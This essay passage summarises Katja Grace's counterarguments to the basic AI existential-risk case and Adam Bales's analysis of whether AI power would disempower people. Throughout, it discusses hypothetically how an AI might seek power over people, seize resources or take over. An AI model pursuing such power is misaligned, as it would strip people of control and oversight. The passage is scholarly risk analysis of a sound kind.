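In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, doubts that intelligence brings as much power as arguments for AI catastrophe assume. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of people discovered and shared, and very little of it from his own intelligence. By this reasoning, an AI somewhat cleverer than a person would be no match for a society.

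Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann, famous for his brilliance, worked on it. She also notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that elephants don't rule over gnats despite being more intelligent. Money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust also bring power, and an AI may have little of any of them.

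These are good reasons not to expect one slightly superhuman system to take over the world. They are much weaker against Karnofsky's argument, since hundreds of millions of copies would amount to a society. Grace accepts this. She thinks AI systems that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, while systems as capable as a million of today's civilisations probably could. How much new thinking AI adds, and how much of it the AI directs towards its own goals, are empirical questions. The IQ figures are also weak evidence about superintelligence, because the difference between two people may be tiny compared with the difference between a person and a superintelligence. Grace replies that people already differ a great deal at tasks such as chess, so if intelligence strongly affected power, we should see that effect among people.

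People will also have AI, so Grace suggests comparing an AI agent with people who have equally good tools. Using a calculator is slower than being gifted at mental arithmetic, but the delay hardly matters for a decision that takes a month. A commenter objects that two AI systems would beat a person working with one, because the person would slow the pair down. That seems likely in a fast cyberattack, but less likely in a construction project that has to wait for concrete to set.

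Grace's most general objection is that the same argument would apply to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do things that no individual can. By that reasoning they should have taken over already, yet people keep them more or less under control. A commenter on the forum post about magic points out that corporations differ from AI in that they can't copy their best employee for the price of more chips or make their staff think faster than people do. The argument about AI therefore depends on copying and speed being large advantages in practice, which is a much more specific claim than that the more intelligent side wins. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but sees no good case for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

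### Does power for AI mean powerlessness for people?

Even a very powerful AI would not necessarily leave people powerless. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales, one of Genewein's co-authors, distinguishes the power to do things from power over someone else. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and the power to do more, and other people gain too because they are healthier. Power over others, by contrast, requires someone to be subject to it.

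The usual reason for expecting an AI to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. This applies to power in the sense of the ability to do things. Concluding directly that people would lose power confuses two meanings of "power", so the argument needs a further step.

Bales describes two ways an AI could harm people. It might seek power over them to use their labour or stop them from interfering, or it might take so much land, energy and material for its own purposes that people could no longer live well. How bad either would be depends on the AI's goals. A system asked for advice on one share purchase in the next minute has little reason to control civilisation, but one that wants as much money as possible, forever and without restrictions, has a reason to take everything.

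Extreme capability doesn't make both of these routes more likely. An AI wants power over people only if it is strong enough to get that power but still has something to gain from their work or fear from their resistance. Bales calls this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. An omnipotent AI would be far above it, with no use for human workers and nothing to fear from human weapons. Critics who say the arguments assume omnipotence have overlooked that omnipotence would remove one of the AI's main motives for dominating people. An omnipotent AI would still threaten people if it wanted the materials they need to survive.

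Within the Goldilocks zone, force may also be a poor choice for an AI. Countries often gain more from trade than from war, because war harms even the winner. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people would have other AI systems on their side. Trade could still leave people dependent on the AI and under its influence, but anyone who predicts this has to explain how it would happen.

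Bales also describes an outcome in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People might live well but have a say in almost nothing that civilisation did. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they cared a little about people, or because people had weapons that made attacking not worthwhile. The second reason makes sense only if the AI systems have limits.

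Bales agrees that if AI systems were vastly more capable than people and had goals without limit, the case for expecting people to lose power would be fairly strong. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.
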